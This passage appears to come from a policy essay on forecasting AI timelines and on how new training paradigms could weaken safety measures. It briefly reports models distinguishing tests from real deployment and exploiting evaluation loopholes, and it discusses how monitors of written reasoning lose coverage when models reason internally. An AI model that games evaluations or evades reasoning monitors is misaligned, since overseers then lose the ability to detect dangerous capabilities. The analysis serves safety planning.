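Five months is too short an estimate of L because it leaves out OpenAI's own work before September 2024 and the time developers took to scale the method up. If Anthropic's later acceleration did come from reasoning training, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to make full use of the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who previously worked at OpenAI, writes in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that companies' rapid scaling of reinforcement learning, which began in 2024, plausibly explains the faster growth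 in time horizons. Companies can't keep that pace once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training computation, so he expected growth in time horizons to fall back towards its long-run rate.

One to two years is therefore a reasonable guess for a method that runs on existing hardware and resembles existing training. A method that needs new chips could take far longer, as lithography techniques did when they needed new masks and resists. The planner can revise L once a candidate method exists, but revising r is much harder.

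### What current forecasts assume

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (The Decoder and Fortune, 2025). More than 60 percent thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, using explicit rules and symbols as older AI programs did.

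This is evidence for a low q if the capability in question is AGI. It is not evidence about r, since a respondent could expect the missing paradigm next year or next century. A low q for AGI also doesn't imply a low q for every dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. For that capability, q was already high with existing methods. A planner who uses AGI surveys to set q for every risk will start some safeguards too late.

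Researchers who break AGI into parts tend to see fewer obstacles. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scores models on ten equally weighted abilities, giving GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. The largest remaining problems on its list are visual processing and continual learning (learning new things after training ends), and it treats both as tractable. But an average can rise steadily while one essential ability stays near zero, so the rise from 27 to 57 percent is weak evidence about how long the last problem will take to solve.

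Forecasts of dates differ partly because they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, later in 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
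| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The last two rows come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25 percent chance of it by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039.

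The experts' near-term forecasts were too cautious. They expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one of 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. This doesn't show that an estimate of 2050 for AGI is too late, because AGI might depend on abilities that METR's tasks don't measure.

The main timeline models have no explicit term for new paradigms. AI Futures Project published a very simple one in 2026. It starts with how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, which Kokotajlo put at a factor of 2. He estimated that the gain, meaning the factor minus one, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

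log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Past paradigms helped produce the five-month doubling time, so extending it assumes either that new ones will keep arriving often enough to sustain the trend or that the trend can continue without them. The group's full model has many more parts, but it also extrapolates trends. In 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether to model new paradigms instead as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope, which would put an arrival rate directly into the model.

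For now, the forecasters use their own judgement to account for missing paradigms. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent, citing rough inputs and unknown problems, among other reasons. Some of that reduction may reflect the chance that current methods fall short, but he doesn't give a separate figure for it. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

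The omission may matter less than other weaknesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the earlier AI Futures model could move the estimated arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes its assumptions easier to inspect but doesn't make the future more predictable.

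Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will raise the arrival rate. Kokotajlo thinks the most plausible weaknesses of current methods are in continual learning and learning from less data. He doubts that AI needs either ability to automate most AI research, and he expects paradigm shifts soon after research speeds up. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view in which current systems might be unable to invent architectures that overcome their own limits. People would then have to make the breakthrough, and r would stay near its past value however much code AI wrote. This dispute is hard to settle in advance because both views are consistent with heavy use of AI for routine research.

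### What a transition does to safeguards

A new paradigm can disrupt safety work even if AI would have become dangerous without it. In the example above, the middle rate gives a 53 percent chance that at least one new paradigm will be invented and in full use within five years. That figure doesn't depend on q, so even someone who is certain that current methods are enough still has to ask whether today's safeguards will work on the models of 2031.

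Monitoring written reasoning is probably the safeguard most vulnerable to such a change. A person or another AI can check a model's written steps for signs of cheating or sabotage, but this is useful only while the model does its important thinking in words. In 2024, researchers at Meta published a method that lets a model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into text. If a method like that became standard, monitors would have little reasoning to read.

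Monitors can also lose coverage without a new paradigm. GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written text could miss the planning for such tasks. Developers could keep reasoning readable and accept some loss of performance, but it is uncertain whether they would do so under competition.

Testing before release has a different weakness, because it relies on people using the same model that was tested. A model with continual learning would keep changing after release, so its test results would gradually go out of date, and evaluators would have to keep retesting it or monitor it in use. Tests are already less reliable than they were. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities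 go undetected.

Rules based on training computation can miss important models trained with efficient methods. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, and a 2025 California law used 10^26 to define a frontier model. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests that the higher threshold already misses important models.

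Suppose the computation needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. A capability that took 10^26 operations then takes 10^25 after:

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years

The shift to reasoning was worth about the same tenfold gain, so a single paradigm change can make a threshold as outdated as 15 months of ordinary progress would. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more models that are harmless because their developers used inefficient methods. A threshold on training computation also leaves out the computation models use while answering, and Bengio and colleagues attribute large gains in mathematics and programming to increasing it. AI Futures Project, whose own model relies on training computation, calls the idea that training computation alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

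Compute thresholds are still useful because a regulator can often learn how much computing power a company plans to use before the model exists, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until after training. A regulator could therefore set a low threshold above which companies must notify it and admit testers, then use the test results to decide what further safeguards apply.

Other safeguards should survive a transition fairly well because they depend little on how developers trained the model. These include protecting model files from theft, giving outside evaluators legal access and reporting accidents. Sarma and colleagues argue similarly that institutions' expertise and monitoring capacity stay useful because they don't depend on a particular architecture.

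For safeguards that don't carry over, the delay L is also the time available to adapt them. If a monitor takes two years to redesign and the new paradigm reaches full use in six months, developers will run powerful models for 18 months without a suitable monitor. A shorter L both brings the capability closer and leaves safety planners less time to respond to a new method. They can reduce the gap by testing safeguards on small models that use candidate methods, before anyone knows which one developers will adopt.

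### Dated plans and triggered plans

A dated plan sets a deadline for having a safeguard ready, such as January 2029. Under a triggered plan, work begins or a restriction takes effect when someone observes a specified sign. Many company safety frameworks contain triggers of this kind, known as if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

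A plan tied to a forecast date could be unstable, as recent revisions show. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The group had attributed the earlier shift to later dates mainly to improvements in its model rather than to new evidence about AI. Revising forecasts this way is sensible, but a government can't keep rescheduling its hiring or legislation by two years.

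Frequent revision can also overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The figure reported in November on METR's new tasks was about 40 hours, closer to the upper part of her original range than to the revised forecast. A planner who had prepared for the whole January range would have needed to revise their plans less.

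Triggers avoid the need to guess a date, but they need careful wording. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger had arguably been met by February 2026. Cotra describes agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually precise. Someone who wanted to delay action could say that such projects don't count.

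Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests meant to last for years, but no single event changed policy dramatically. Experts argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on unforeseen circumstances. Sarma and colleagues recommend using indicators to structure regular reassessment, without committing in advance to particular responses. This preserves flexibility, but it also lets companies and governments explain away every warning. For the most severe risks, a binding minimum response, such as pausing a release until outside testers have examined the model, seems worth the loss of flexibility.

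A trigger also has to fire early enough. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the relevant time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow about tenfold during the work:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The trigger should therefore fire when AI can do tasks a tenth as long as the dangerous ones. If the doubling time were seven months, it could wait until AI can do tasks a third as long. A new paradigm could also cause a sudden jump, so a careful planner would set the trigger at even shorter tasks. For safeguards that take many years, such as training a large staff of evaluators, the trigger would have to fire so early that the planner might as well start now.

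### Signs that a paradigm is changing

Capability triggers indicate that a risk is near. Planners also need signs that the training method is changing, because the method affects which safeguards will work.

| Sign | What it could mean | Who can see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps while pretraining loss stays flat | A later stage of training has become more powerful, as happened with o3 | Developers |
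| Companies move a large share of computing power to a new kind of training | They have found another activity in which more computation improves results | Developers and auditors |
| Several companies release the same new type of model within months | The method works and rivals can copy it | Anyone |
| Models retain skills learned after release, or need far fewer examples | A suspected limit of current methods is disappearing | Developers, then outside testers |
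| Models do longer tasks without written reasoning | Monitors that read the reasoning cover less of the work | Outside testers |
| AI takes over more choices of research direction | The arrival rate may rise | Developers |

Most early signs of a new training paradigm are visible only inside AI companies. By the time several companies release the same kind of model, as happened with reasoning models, the method is already in use and outsiders have lost most of the warning time. This is a practical argument for giving auditors access to training plans as well as finished models, although companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse.

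No single sign of a new paradigm is reliable. A company might move computing power because of a security problem, and a capability jump might come from better data. Statistical tests for acceleration also raise false alarms, as Ho and colleagues found with artificial data. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect indicators and updating them often, since yearly assessments would be too slow if major capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They write that on short timelines, forecasting might become more like quantitative finance than technology roadmapping.

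### Whether wide ranges justify early action

The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too soon. If dangerous capabilities arrive in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. Preparing by then for capabilities that don't arrive until 2050 would mean paying for evaluators and monitoring somewhat early, and society would probably find other uses for them in the meantime.

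Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss if the dangerous capability arrives within five years. It is worth building if its cost, as a fraction of that loss, is less than the probability of arrival. In the illustrative range, that probability is 40 to 92 percent, depending on which of the three arrival rates is used. A safeguard that costs less than 40 percent of the loss is therefore worth building at all three rates, and one that costs more than 92 percent is not worth building at any of them. The uncertainty about paradigms affects the decision only when the cost falls between those limits.

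By this calculation, safeguards that work under any paradigm are the better investment. A safeguard that works only with current methods helps only if those methods produce the danger, which has a 30 percent chance in the example. The wide range of arrival estimates is therefore a reason to spend early on general preparation more than on perfecting a tool for today's models.

Critics can fairly object that b is as uncertain as the arrival rate. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that almost any spending passes the test if a planner assumes a large enough catastrophe. They also list drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Early rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open research and hold back AI tools that defenders need. Nobody can count the useful projects that such rules prevent. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too soon can entrench measures that don't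 work, a particular danger if legislators write today's training method into law.

Waiting can also be reasonable when an action is expensive and better information will arrive soon. Evidence about particular capabilities does arrive soon, because testers can examine each new model within weeks. But even 16 more years of data would leave a wide range of estimates for the arrival rate, so a government that waits for an agreed rate will in practice keep its current policy by default.

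Burdensome restrictions can therefore often wait for such evidence, if the people and legal powers needed to act on it are already in place. Sarma and colleagues still advise safety planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building evaluation capacity too early is a much smaller mistake than discovering a dangerous capability without it. They also warn that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, before many of the preparations they recommend would be ready. On that schedule, a planner should begin with what can be in place within months, such as agreements for outside testing and the security of existing models.
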